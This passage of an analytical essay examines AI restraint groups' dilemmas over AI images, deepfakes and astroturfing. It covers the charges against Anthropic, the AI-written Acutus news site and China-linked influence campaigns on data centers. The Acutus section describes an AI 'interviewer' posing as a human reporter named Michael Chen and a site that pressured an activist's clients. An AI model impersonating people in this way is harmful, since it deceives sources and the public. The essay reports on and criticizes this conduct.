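That last result should worry restraint groups because it suggests that sympathizers care about consistency too. But the researcher in the survey was giving personal advice and ignoring it. The nearest equivalent would be a campaigner who tells people to give up chatbots while using one every day, whereas a campaigner who asks Congress to license developers is not giving advice about anyone's habits. A later study by the same team, published in 2019, found that a communicator's carbon footprint also affected support for climate policies, so asking for a law instead of a change of habits does not remove the risk. It also found that much of the damage disappeared if the communicator had since cut their emissions. Both studies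 measured what people said they would do or support, which is easier to change than how they vote or how much electricity they use.

### The argument over AI pictures

An activist for other causes, veganism and climate, posted AI-generated comics about a heatwave and animal farming, and disclosed how they were made. Readers discussed the pictures' water use, copyright and ugliness, and asked how anyone who claimed to care about the environment could use AI. The activist did not want to hide the use of AI, and decided to work mostly from personal photographs and free stock images.

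The environmental complaint was probably weak. By a commonly cited estimate, generating a thousand images uses about three kilowatt-hours of electricity, a small fraction of what a household uses in a day or two. But the comics failed because of what readers believed about AI, so better figures would not have helped.

Machines Against the Rage's *Dear orgs, please stop using AI* (2026) expresses the same hostility from a supporter's side. The blogger follows many advocacy groups and takes AI-generated songs and graphics as a sign that a group doesn't care about its work. The blogger normally blocks any account that uses AI, but admits to exempting these groups to avoid having to block them all. This is one person's opinion, but it suggests that groups may lose respect before they lose followers. The post also shows how hard the ban is to keep, since the blogger concedes that nobody can easily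 tell what is AI-generated and asks groups to leave out anything they cannot confirm is human work.

Artists and writers are some of the likeliest allies of restraint groups. In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety gathered signatures for *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which was directed against the developer Anthropic. The signatories included the head of the Authors Guild and the novelists Joanne Harris and Chuck Wendig, alongside the leaders of PauseAI and ControlAI. Many artists and writers object to image generators because developers trained them on artists' work without permission or payment. A restraint group that used one would be siding, in a small way, with those developers against its allies, whatever its view on superintelligence.

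Photographs raise an additional problem because people treat them as evidence. Willison (2023) described a "massive backlash" after Amnesty International's Norwegian branch illustrated police violence in Colombia with AI-generated images. Amnesty had a decent reason for using them: it wanted to avoid exposing protesters who had covered their faces for safety. Willison still thought this was very risky and agreed with critics that it undermined Amnesty's credibility. A restraint group would run a similar risk if it illustrated a real AI accident with an invented scene. A cartoon robot would be safer, since people would be unlikely to mistake it for a record of what happened.

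Abstaining from AI-generated images also has disadvantages. In May 2024, after a strike killed dozens of people in a camp for displaced Palestinians, an apparently AI-generated image with the words "All Eyes on Rafah" spread around the world. In the Los Angeles Times' *'All Eyes on Rafah.'* (2024), the social media consultant Matt Navarra called it one of the first major examples of AI in viral activism. He said that generating an image can help activists avoid copyright problems and get around social media platforms' rules. A photographer might have needed days to reach the camp, and many platforms limit pictures of the dead.

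A single success is weak evidence of what an ordinary AI image achieves, since most presumably get little attention, as most posts do. But small groups also benefit from cheap images in more modest ways. A trainer in Uganda who could never have afforded an artist used AI to make 20 realistic images of land disputes and interpersonal violence for a course on settling conflicts. The images worked well, although nearly all the participants believed the people in them were real, which an organizer might reasonably have wanted to correct.

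Some effective altruists who discussed AI art in 2025 objected to abstaining on more principled grounds. They thought the usual complaints about AI art were mistaken, and felt it was dishonest to act on a public mood they did not share. PauseAI is open to this criticism because it forbids "tactical self-censorship", meaning hiding how worried one is in order to seem credible. Avoiding AI images for the sake of appearances looks a little like that. But PauseAI says publicly what it thinks of AI use and why it has the rule, so it misleads nobody about its beliefs.

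PauseAI gives up fairly little under its compromise, since its members can still use AI for research and translation, which probably save them more time than generating pictures would. A group can also replace the pictures. One cartoonist suggested to the climate activist that campaigns offer a small fee or hold a contest, because many cartoonists need the work and an audience. Photographs of real protests also show that people turned up, which generated images can't do.

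### Synthetic media made to warn people

PauseAI's rule has no exception for fakes made to warn people about fakes. Such a warning can be powerful because people who have just been fooled by a synthetic voice know from experience that it can happen. The advert for AI regulation that opens with AI-generated women apparently uses this method.

ControlAI campaigned against deepfakes from December 2023 to June 2024. In its *Campaign against Deepfakes*, it defined them as voices, images or videos that AI generates without the subject's consent and that a reasonable person would mistake for real. It wanted to ban them across the whole supply chain, including the companies whose tools produce them. It drafted bills for Britain and the United States and won the public support of 64 British legislators.

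Suppose ControlAI had wanted to shock the House of Commons with a fake video of a member of Parliament. If the member had not consented and viewers took the video for real, it would have been a deepfake under ControlAI's own definition. The group would have been doing what it wanted to outlaw, even with good intentions. With the member's consent, the same video would have fallen outside the definition. Dozens of legislators had endorsed the campaign, so ControlAI could probably have found a volunteer among them.

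A label also helps, but it may not stay attached. In 2018 BuzzFeed released a video in which a synthetic Barack Obama insulted Donald Trump before the comedian Jordan Peele revealed himself as the speaker and warned viewers about such fakes. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020), in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, showed a sample of 2,005 people in Britain either the whole video or clips that left out the explanation. The clips left more people unsure whether Obama had said the words than convinced that he had. People who saw the full video were less likely to be unsure, and uncertainty was associated with lower trust in news on social media.

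A restraint group that releases a warning deepfake must therefore expect someone to cut off the warning. It can reduce the harm by putting a visible label on every frame and having the fake person say something harmless. Even so, a movement that relies on news reports about AI accidents has little to gain from making people doubt what they see. It could often make the same point with a fake that criminals have already used, if showing it again would not hurt the victim.

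ControlAI faced a different complaint about sincerity. One participant in a discussion of AI safety strategy was glad that it had stopped focusing on deepfakes, saying that campaigns about present-day harms often become somewhat dishonest scaremongering. On Jordan's account, a group that mainly fears extinction but talks only about fake videos would also send a false signal, this one about its motives. ControlAI has since made superintelligence its open priority.

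### The charge against Anthropic

Restraint campaigners have themselves accused Anthropic of hypocrisy for warning about AI while building it. *The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. Its signatories wrote that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first", and called it "not a safe AI company". They also accused it of using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff.

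Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, summarizes three charges against Anthropic by the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the statement. The center said that Anthropic had warned about AI that improves itself while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, in February had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

Anthropic's leaders had warned about AI's risks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Congress in 2023 that AI could enable people to create bioweapons within two to three years. Amodei and three other senior figures at the company also signed an earlier statement on the risk of extinction, organized by the Center for AI Safety, which was now campaigning against them.

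People who want opposite things signed the statement. The signatories included Samin, the leaders of PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute, and Rob Pike, the programmer whom the AI Village had thanked by email. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, also signed. PauseAI wants Anthropic to act on its warnings, while Verdon could have signed because he wants the company to stop giving them. Both can support an accusation of inconsistency because it doesn't specify whether the company should change its warnings or its actions.

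This inconsistency is still much more serious than a campaigner's use of a chatbot. Anthropic trains the kind of models it warns about, while a PauseAI volunteer who uses a chatbot to translate a leaflet does not. The company also decides what it builds and profits from building it. If its reputation for caution helps it hire researchers and raise money, as the signatories believe, then its warnings help it build those models.

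Jordan's finding about honest hypocrites complicates the charge. Anthropic openly builds advanced AI, and anyone who buys its shares knows this, so warning about AI while building it does not by itself send a false signal. The accusation that Anthropic broke its commitments is more damaging in this respect. People use a promise to pause to judge how a company will behave in a crisis, and some may have joined, invested in or defended Anthropic because of such a promise.

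The AI safety researcher Nate Soares says the usual defense of companies like Anthropic is that they cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares, posting as So8res (2026), was unsure whether this could justify building a technology that threatens everyone's life, but he had no doubt that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances. He thought Anthropic was failing in that duty, and complained that Amodei changed the subject when an interviewer asked him in September whether AI could kill everyone.

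This defense, like the one for PauseAI's chatbots, is that abstaining would achieve nothing because the risk would remain. That is almost certainly true of fifty subscriptions, but it is much more doubtful for a leading developer, because each of its releases gives its rivals a reason to hurry. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned in September 2026 and said that both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. If he is right, Anthropic is partly responsible for the race that it says it cannot stop. But if Anthropic closed, its researchers might go to a less careful company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took a middle position in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), writing that a company can be the best available and still not be good enough.

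Anthropic's lobbying might show whether it is trying to change the circumstances, but people interpret it differently. In October 2026, a month before the statement, someone leaked a federal AI safety bill that the company had drafted. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said that congressional offices had asked to see Anthropic's existing proposals as a bill, and that the draft left out some of the provisions the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that circulating a bill tells legislators what you are asking for. He doubted that the draft was better than no law, because it would have overridden so many state laws. Such a compromise might be acceptable to a company that feared its own product and wanted to get something passed, or to one that wanted weak rules.

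Anthropic's funding of advocates for regulation is just as ambiguous. Its gift to Public First Action supports candidates who favor stronger oversight of AI, including oversight of Anthropic. Most companies do less about their own warnings, so the gift is some evidence that Anthropic means what it says. But a large developer may also benefit from rules that it can afford to follow and a smaller rival cannot. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) raised the general question of what such companies have to gain by warning people about their own systems.

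Accepting Anthropic's money creates a worse problem for a group than using a chatbot would. Public First Action is not being hypocritical, because it wants oversight and has never demanded that Anthropic stop. But voters cannot tell whether it doesn't call for a halt because it thinks a halt is a bad idea or because its donor would object. It might have chosen the same policy without the money, but that would be very hard to prove. PauseAI can say that it has no stake in an AI company and is free to speak its mind, which is harder for a group funded by Anthropic to say, even if it never publishes an AI-generated image.

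## The automated news site that attacked AI safety advocates

The Wire by Acutus, a website written mostly by AI, published articles against PauseAI while PauseAI was keeping AI-generated pictures out of its own campaigns. The site went online on 29 December 2025 and described its work as independent, expert-sourced journalism. In April 2026, Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, received an email from a Michael Chen, who claimed to be a reporter for the site and wanted comment on an AI bill in Tennessee. The email already gave the article's title and used loaded framing, and Chen would accept only written answers.

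Calvin sent it to Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a nonprofit that investigates AI companies. On 24 April, Johnston published *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* in Model Republic, the Midas Project's publication. He concluded that Chen was almost certainly software and that Acutus almost certainly had no human reporters. By then, Acutus had published 94 articles without naming any writers or editors.

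### From prompt to published story

Johnston worked out the process mainly from code that the site sent to every visitor's browser, which included its operators' internal forms. A public web address also returned the whole database of stories, with a record of how the software had handled each one. He called his account a best guess because he had read the code but had not seen anyone use the software.

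An operator began by creating a topic. The form had fields for background that the AI could use in the story and for questions that an "AI interviewer" could put to sources. This interviewer apparently wrote to people as Michael Chen and uploaded their answers. The operator then pressed a button to generate a draft, and could press another for a different version. Other tools extracted quotations from research notes and checked grammar.

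Next, an AI reviewer checked the draft's style, quotations, sources and facts, and proposed corrections. Someone, presumably a person, then settled each issue. The median time from the first of these decisions to the last was 44 seconds, and publication typically followed 10 seconds later. These figures exclude any earlier reading, so they don't prove that nobody read the articles. The operators also published all 42 stories, out of 94, that the reviewer had marked as needing revision. This is better evidence of carelessness, though the software may have failed to update the verdicts after corrections.

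Many of the quotations seem to have come from text already on the web. At least one came from Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, who wrote on LinkedIn that he was "pleased to share my thoughts" with what he described as a group of independent journalists. The article that quoted him, on hiring people for their skills, came out eight days before a bill on that subject reached the House floor. Other articles quoted unnamed Republican staffers and strategists whose remarks conveniently suited the argument. Johnston suspects that someone fed these quotations to the software.

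The operators let other publishers reprint the articles for free and called this a wire service. They also added files that help AI models read the site. One of these promised a "zero-hallucination editorial standard", which suggests that AI wrote the articles, since "hallucination" usually refers to errors made by AI models.

### How much the AI detector proves

Johnston ran all 94 articles through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. It classified 65 (69 percent) as fully AI-generated, 26 as partly AI-generated, and three as human-written. He wrote that Pangram credibly claims to almost never flag human writing as AI-generated, but he gave no figures to support this.

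His conclusion would hold even if the detector were much less accurate. If people had written all 94 articles and the program wrongly flagged 5 percent of human texts, it should have flagged about five articles, not 65. This assumes that the errors are independent, but a detector that mistook one writer's stiff prose for a machine's could repeat the mistake in everything that person wrote. The site's records make that explanation very unlikely, because they also contained a field called "aiOriginalText", which kept the AI's first wording beside the suggested change.

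Detectors are much less reliable as evidence about a single message. Pangram also flagged Chen's email, but the "AI interviewer" in the code and the lack of any trace of Chen are better reasons to think he didn't exist. Even a detector with a 1 percent false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 100 letters if a legislator's staff checked 10,000 that people had written themselves. The label "partly AI-generated" is also vague, because it could describe a text that AI drafted and a person corrected, or the reverse.

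### The articles about PauseAI and John Sherman

About 15 percent of the articles, or roughly 14, were about AI. They criticized states that regulate it, cast doubt on Anthropic, and blamed the rhetoric of journalists and grassroots organizers for violence against OpenAI.

Chen had also written to PauseAI in February, two months before he contacted Calvin. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* says he wanted a response to an article about "escalating anti-AI radicalism". After an attack on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, Acutus quickly condemned PauseAI and portrayed AI safety advocates as engaging in "anti-technology extremism". A reader commenting on Johnston's investigation complained that the site had published lies about PauseAI and never corrected them, even after the reader pointed them out.

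The site treated John Sherman more aggressively. Sherman is a former broadcast journalist who campaigns for AI safety and runs a video production firm. He had suggested on his podcast that people would burn down data centers if they understood the risks of AI. Acutus named every client listed by his firm, which has nothing to do with the podcast, and reported that it had asked each one whether it intended to keep working with him. None would comment on the record, but Acutus reported that one had "privately indicated" it no longer did. Acutus also named a former lieutenant governor who advises Sherman's nonprofit, complaining that she "did not denounce the calls for violence".

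Sherman's remark was fair to report on, and a human reporter might also have called some of his clients. But a reporter has limited time and a reputation to protect, and the clients could have asked who the reporter was and complained to an editor. If the AI interviewer sent these inquiries, as Johnston seems to assume, pressing an activist's customers took little effort and carried little risk. The inquiries could also have hurt Sherman's business even if nobody read the article.

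### Who was behind the site

Johnston wrote in his headline that OpenAI's super PAC appeared to be funding Acutus, but he found no record of a payment. He based the claim on a series of business relationships, most of them public, and inferred that work on the site had come through those same relationships.

The first clues connect Acutus to Patrick Hynes, the president of Novus Public Affairs, a Republican public relations firm. Johnston found only four posts on X that linked to Acutus. Hynes wrote one and reposted another. An Acutus article also quoted him, speaking for Novus, and a surprising number of articles covered politics in Maine and in New Hampshire, where he is based. The site's internal records list statements from PhRMA, a drug makers' trade group and Novus client, among the sources for an article attacking pharmacy benefit managers, the middlemen in drug pricing. The published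 article quoted nobody from PhRMA.

Johnston inferred from this that Novus ran the site. Each fact on its own could have an innocent explanation, since a publicist in New Hampshire may well share local news, and anyone can find a trade group's statements. Together they make it likely that Novus was involved, but they would also fit a site that somebody else ran and Novus used for its clients.

Novus's website lists Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, as a client. The list does not show what Novus did for the firm or whether any of it concerned AI. Targeted Victory's chief executive, Zac Moffatt, co-founded Leading the Future, the $125 million super PAC that opposes candidates who want stricter AI regulation. This connection is well documented, but it does not show that Leading the Future ordered the articles. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was one of the super PAC's main donors.

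Each link in this chain adds uncertainty. Suppose a reader thought there was an 80 percent chance that Novus ran Acutus. If it did, suppose there was an 80 percent chance that Targeted Victory hired Novus for the AI articles, and if that was also true, an 80 percent chance that it did so for Leading the Future. The probability of all three would be 0.8³, or about 51 percent, without including any link to OpenAI.

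Two other news reports added no evidence about who ran the site. In *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*, Landymore called the existing evidence circumstantial and "not a smoking gun", and had received no reply from OpenAI when the story ran. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* summarized the same findings.

Johnston also has an interest in the outcome. The Midas Project criticizes OpenAI, and he believes the same political network attacked him personally through an anonymous account with AI-generated tweets. This is a reason to be careful with his headline, but it matters less for what he says about the code, because anyone could open the site and check it. One reader said Model Republic should itself be clearer about who writes and funds it, which seems fair to ask of a publication that exposes hidden sponsors.

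### What Leading the Future and OpenAI admitted

The best confirmation came from the super PAC Leading the Future, whose response appears in Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry: "We were not aware of this platform until we saw the article". The super PAC added that apparently "a third-party vendor used it without our knowledge", and that it had stopped working with that vendor.

This statement makes much of Johnston's chain unnecessary, because an organization with strong reason to deny a connection conceded that one of its contractors had probably used Acutus. The organization did not name the contractor or explain what the contractor used the site for, so the statement does not show that Novus ran the site or that Leading the Future knowingly paid for an article. Some critics went further than the evidence. Tech Oversight, an advocacy group, announced that the research had shown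 Leading the Future "was behind" the site. PauseAI wrote that the trail appeared to lead back to OpenAI.

OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published on 1 June, addresses the super PAC but does not mention Acutus. It says that Brockman and his wife gave money in a personal capacity and that the company had not donated to any super PAC. It adds: "OpenAI does not direct the activities of LTF, or have visibility into their operations." It also says that groups advocating on AI should be honest about whom they represent and should not astroturf.

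A month earlier, Nathan Leamer had given a different account. He runs Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, which does not have to name its donors. According to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, he said in a text message that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". He later said the corporate funders "all have a say". Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI denied donating to Build American AI, and said its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, had been consulted when the super PAC was starting but was no longer involved.

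Leamer may have been speaking imprecisely about Brockman's money, or he may have known something that the official statements left out. His messages make it more likely that OpenAI had some influence over the network, but they are not about Acutus.

Days after OpenAI condemned astroturfing, Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor was behind several anonymous accounts on X. Johnston and the journalist Taylor Lorenz had connected Build American AI to two of the accounts, which seemed to be on opposite sides of the debate. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who worry about AI, while "John Doomer" pretended to be one of them. Two weeks before the attack on Altman's home, "John Doomer" responded to a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the words "we don't call 911". The account also boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to clog their data centers' ventilation.

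The fake radical account "John Doomer" may have been more dangerous to restraint groups than Acutus was, because it could supply extremist statements that hostile writers would otherwise have to find. No evidence shows that the people behind the account and Acutus worked together, or that anyone used the account's posts in an article. But figures tied to the super PAC had blamed this kind of rhetoric for the attack on Altman, while a vendor for the super PAC's own nonprofit was producing it through the account.

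### What the operation achieved

Acutus seems to have failed as propaganda. Johnston found almost no mention of it elsewhere, apart from the four posts on X. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* called it a "dismal failure" with almost no traffic, and blamed dull articles, an ugly design and no clear subject, which would have put readers off even if people had written the articles. The site published nothing new after the investigation.

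These measures are indirect because nobody outside the site has published its visitor numbers. A site can also reach people who never visit it. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported that ChatGPT's answers had included material from sites of unknown origin that pose as local newspapers in contested House districts. Acutus's files for AI models suggest that its operators hoped chatbots would use its material too. There is no sign that they succeeded, but counts of human readers would not show it if they had.

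The site's exposure brought bad publicity to the people ultimately linked to it. OpenAI's staff were already uneasy about Leading the Future, and at a tense meeting in May they pressed Lehane to clarify the company's relationship with it. After the June statement, one researcher was glad to have something to show congressional staff. In July, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reported that seven employees had given more than $215,000 to a rival super PAC that supports tighter safety rules. By October, Brockman had decided not to complete the $50 million donation he and his wife had promised, according to a *New York Times* report summarized in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026).

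Acutus had very few readers and can't account for all of this reaction. Leading the Future had also spent millions attacking candidates and had used paid influencers. Many of its critics disagreed with its policies, so only part of the reaction was backlash against its methods. Acutus probably contributed, because an invented reporter is easy to describe and hard to defend, but no one has measured how much.

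### Larger networks and OpenAI's rules

Michael Chen was an unconvincing persona, with no history on the web, a generic address and a job at an unknown publication. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, which appeared in *Science* in January 2026, describes a more capable operation, in which many AI agents coordinate, join online communities and fake consensus. Such an operation could have invented a dozen colleagues for Chen, each with years of posts, as well as readers to share their articles and local residents to quote in them.

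The paper warns about what such systems could do, and Acutus is much too crude to confirm that warning. But large networks of fake personas are already used in AI policy debates. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* (November 2026) traces thousands of posts to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have closed. The accounts praised Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and attacked limits on chip exports, which some see as a way to slow AI development abroad. The posts helped Nvidia's cause, but that alone does not show Nvidia paid for them.

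According to Johnston, OpenAI's rules forbid using its products for political campaigning or lobbying. He adds that OpenAI has removed a warning about AI-generated political influence campaigns from its safety framework. He suggests that Acutus might have run on OpenAI's models, which would have broken the rule, but he found nothing in the code that identifies the model. The file meant for ChatGPT shows only that the operators wanted ChatGPT to read the site.

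As Johnston describes it, the rule covers the activity whether or not anyone is deceived. A restraint group that used ChatGPT to draft openly labeled letters to Congress could therefore break it too, and might lose its account in the middle of a campaign. TechLetters' *AI propaganda factories* argues that bans on general-purpose tools achieve little once developers have released a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it on their own machines. If that is right, company rules mostly restrain people who are willing to follow them, since a covert operator can easily switch to such a model. The paper favors having governments and platforms disrupt the coordination between accounts instead.

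### Whether restraint groups should do the same

A restraint campaigner could conclude from this that the movement has to use the same tactics. The industry's allies have more money and have used invented reporters and fake activists. If only one side keeps to the rules, legislators will hear a distorted debate, and that side may lose on a question it considers a matter of survival.

Acutus is a weak example for this argument because it persuaded so few people. A restraint group that matched its output would have published 94 articles that almost nobody read. A better-run site might have worked, and some operations may have succeeded without ever being exposed. But a campaigner who relies on that possibility is copying methods whose results are unknown, despite a fairly well understood risk of exposure.

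That risk grows with the very scale that makes AI attractive. Chen's email was Acutus's undoing because it reached someone who knew an investigator. Suppose each person who gets such a message has a 1 percent chance of looking into it properly. The chance that at least one of *n* recipients does so is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

This comes to about 63 percent after 100 messages and 95 percent after 300. The real chance per message could be much lower, and better personas would lower it further, but a campaign that sends tens of thousands of messages needs it to be tiny.

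A covert campaign can't deter people who don't know about it, and restraint groups that announced theirs to deter the industry's allies would expose themselves. This weakens an argument sometimes made for matching the allies' tactics, which is that the allies will stop once they suffer the same treatment.

The most effective intervention for AI restraint in 2026 was a real person's resignation. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and his posts drew 173 million views, according to *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026). A polling firm found that the issue gained more public attention in a week than it had in the previous year. Campaigners cannot produce such an event on demand, and thousands of sincere warnings get no attention. But people listened to Coxon largely because he had worked inside the companies,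 and a persona account that claimed the same experience would have been exposed as soon as a journalist called Anthropic.

The other argument is that restraint groups gained something when their opponents were caught, and would lose it if they used invented reporters themselves. The gain was modest. Leading the Future dropped a contractor, and OpenAI publicly condemned astroturfing, which gave restraint groups a standard they could hold OpenAI's allies to. PauseAI could also describe the affair as evidence for its own case, since it showed AI being used to influence the public unnoticed.

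It did not stop the attacks. After Coxon's resignation, Johnston collected more than 10,000 tweets and found dozens of accounts accusing AI safety advocates of extremism or of running a paid influence campaign. Many belonged to people openly tied to the AI industry, its political groups or the White House, though some had no known connection. He thought the effort was working in many ways. His figures cannot measure how much of the criticism was sincere, because he searched for accounts that were already making these accusations, but they suggest that a well-connected campaign does not need fake people.

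The accusation was older. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Listeners could doubt Sacks's claim because it was only an allegation. One confirmed network of fake parents or fake whistleblowers would have given him proof, and he could have used it against Coxon, who had nothing to do with it. Campaigners therefore have a reason to avoid astroturfing even if opponents will accuse them of it whatever they do, and a cynic might conclude that they may as well get the benefit. Johnston himself concedes that many well-funded groups promote warnings about AI and that they deserve skepticism, so the accusation already has some basis.

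"John Doomer" gives restraint groups a more practical reason not to run personas of their own. When a violent post appears under an anonymous name, PauseAI can say that it does not run such accounts, and reporters have some reason to believe it. The movement needs such denials to be convincing because opponents are trying to portray it as dangerous. If PauseAI ran fifty harmless personas, its denial would be false, and anyone who found them would suspect it of running the violent one too.

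Restraint groups can still use AI for research. Johnston used AI tools to search for and sort the tweets in his September investigation, and said so. Such research lets a small organization examine far more of its opponents' activity than its staff could read, without presenting invented people as real.

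## The China-linked posts against data centers and the discrediting of real opponents

Fake accounts can also damage a movement by agreeing with it. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (10 June 2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned, both probably run from China. One group had produced posts against data centers, which companies use to train and run AI.

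Opposing a local data center and wanting to restrain AI are separate positions. Many residents object to the noise or the electricity bills, and ControlAI does not support data center moratoriums. But both kinds of campaign threaten the AI industry's plans, and some politicians treat them as the same.

### What the accounts posted

OpenAI called the first group "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and hid their location, since OpenAI does not allow access from China. They asked for short comments and pictures that blamed AI for rising electricity costs. They based some comic strips on a real regional newspaper's report on a capacity auction, in which a grid operator pays power companies to guarantee future supply. The comments blamed data centers for the higher auction price and said households would end up paying it. Accounts on X that were probably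 fake posted this material alongside links to real news stories. One of their hashtags was #datacentersuccess, even though the campaign opposed data centers.

OpenAI objected to the operators posing as Americans and hiding their motives, but did not claim that their posts about electricity were false. The same operators tried to get ChatGPT to insult Chinese dissidents abroad, which it partly refused to do, and had it edit a work report about Facebook. The report laid out a plan much more sophisticated than the comic strips. It recommended building believable personas out of everyday content, having the accounts interact with one another, buying adverts and keeping backup accounts.

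OpenAI called the second group "Tech and Tariffs". The group made comments and cartoons attacking American tariffs and technology policy, with instructions to show President Trump but never China's leader, Xi Jinping. Related accounts on X falsely claimed that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data.

OpenAI did not directly attribute either operation to the Chinese government, as CyberScoop's *OpenAI* points out. OpenAI thought the Bandwagon operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments among its clients. Users in the second group wrote like people connected to China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution they belonged to. One described the group's accounts as a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with criticism.

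OpenAI found no sign that the data center campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts. The company put "Tech and Tariffs" in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which ranks influence operations by how far they spread, because the activity stayed on one platform and did not catch on. CyberScoop reports that the two campaigns received ratings of 1 and 2. Ben Nimmo, who led the investigation, told reporters that the debate over data centers "existed already." He saw no signs that the attempt to interfere in it had succeeded.

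### Whether outside researchers agree

OpenAI needs data centers, so it gains if people associate opposition to them with China. Only OpenAI saw the prompts, so outsiders cannot fully check the attribution. But its interest would lead it to exaggerate the operation's success, so its finding that the operation failed to gain much reach is more believable than a claim of great influence would have been.

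Independent researchers mostly agree that the foreign effort was small. In Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, said, "We haven't found much." He could not rule out secret payments to influencers, but thought China didn't need to make them. The analysis company Graphika had followed opposition to data centers across several platforms for a year. In WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers*, Graphika analyst Dina Sadek said that Americans were leading the online conversation. She named two exceptions: a network with AI-generated avatars that occasionally mentioned US technology companies, and some Facebook pages, often run from Bangladesh, that may exist only to make money.

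The security company Alethea was more alarmed. Its report *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026) found Russian, Chinese and, to a lesser extent, other foreign campaigns amplifying local opposition that it accepted was genuine. It warned that this activity could stall permits and radicalize protesters. But when Richards asked about the effect for *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (2026), the company replied that its analysis did not try to measure impact. Richards also observed that nearly every example was of foreigners translating, reposting or commenting on American journalism, often for readers outside the United States. A Chinese outlet that repeats a Reuters story about electricity bills may well want to hurt American industry, but the story can still be accurate and people's worries about their bills can still be real.

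According to *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (Walker, 2026), X announced in late August that it had also identified 200,000 accounts in a suspected Chinese bot farm, about 200 of which (0.1 percent) had posted about data centers. X has an interest in the issue because its owner, Elon Musk, has AI businesses that depend on data centers.

The same article cites University of Pennsylvania surveys in which opposition to new local data centers rose by 12 percentage points between early spring and August, to 61 percent. A 12-point rise represents about 30 million American adults, so those 200 accounts would each have had to change about 150,000 minds in five months to cause all of it. There may be other accounts that nobody has found, but they would have had to change millions of minds to cause much of the rise. Andy Masley, a blogger who calls himself pro-market and has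 little sympathy with the backlash, reviewed the main claims in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* (2026) and judged the foreign effect to be negligible so far.

### The accusations against real opponents

The best-documented accusation came a month before OpenAI's report. The television personality Kevin O'Leary has invested in Stratos, a data center project planned for 40,000 acres in Box Elder County, Utah. Hundreds of residents protested when county commissioners approved it in May 2026. O'Leary then told interviewers that his staff had traced a wave of misinformation to "two cells" in Utah working for the Chinese Communist Party. He named Alliance for a Better Utah, a nonprofit, and Elevate Strategies, a firm that advises Democratic candidates.

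Both had criticized the project online, but neither was leading the protests. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Kevin O’Leary claimed opposition to his Utah data center was fueled by*, reports that one of the people O'Leary accused had appeared in a single video about Stratos, and that another had said nothing about it in public. NPR checked the nonprofit's tax records for the supposed millions from China and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade. The nonprofit at first treated the charge as a joke and made a fundraising video featuring a hammer and sickle.

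On 25 June, after receiving a legal demand, O'Leary posted that he had "no evidence" that China or its Communist Party funded the groups or the people he had named. In July the two organizations and their founders sued him and Fox News, which had broadcast some of his remarks. Their complaint, *Alliance for a Better Utah v. O’Leary* (2026), quotes him calling the accusations "irrefutable fact". The plaintiffs say they have lost money and received threats to their safety. O'Leary's lawyer called the suit a "cash grab", and Fox says it corrected the record on every program involved.

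The accusation does not seem to have saved the project's political supporters. The president of the Utah senate, who had championed Stratos, lost his seat, as did two of the commissioners who had voted for it. O'Leary cut the area available for development to 10,000 acres. Voters may have had many reasons, and nobody has measured how much the talk of China affected their votes. The people O'Leary named describe harm that would be just as real even if no voter believed him.

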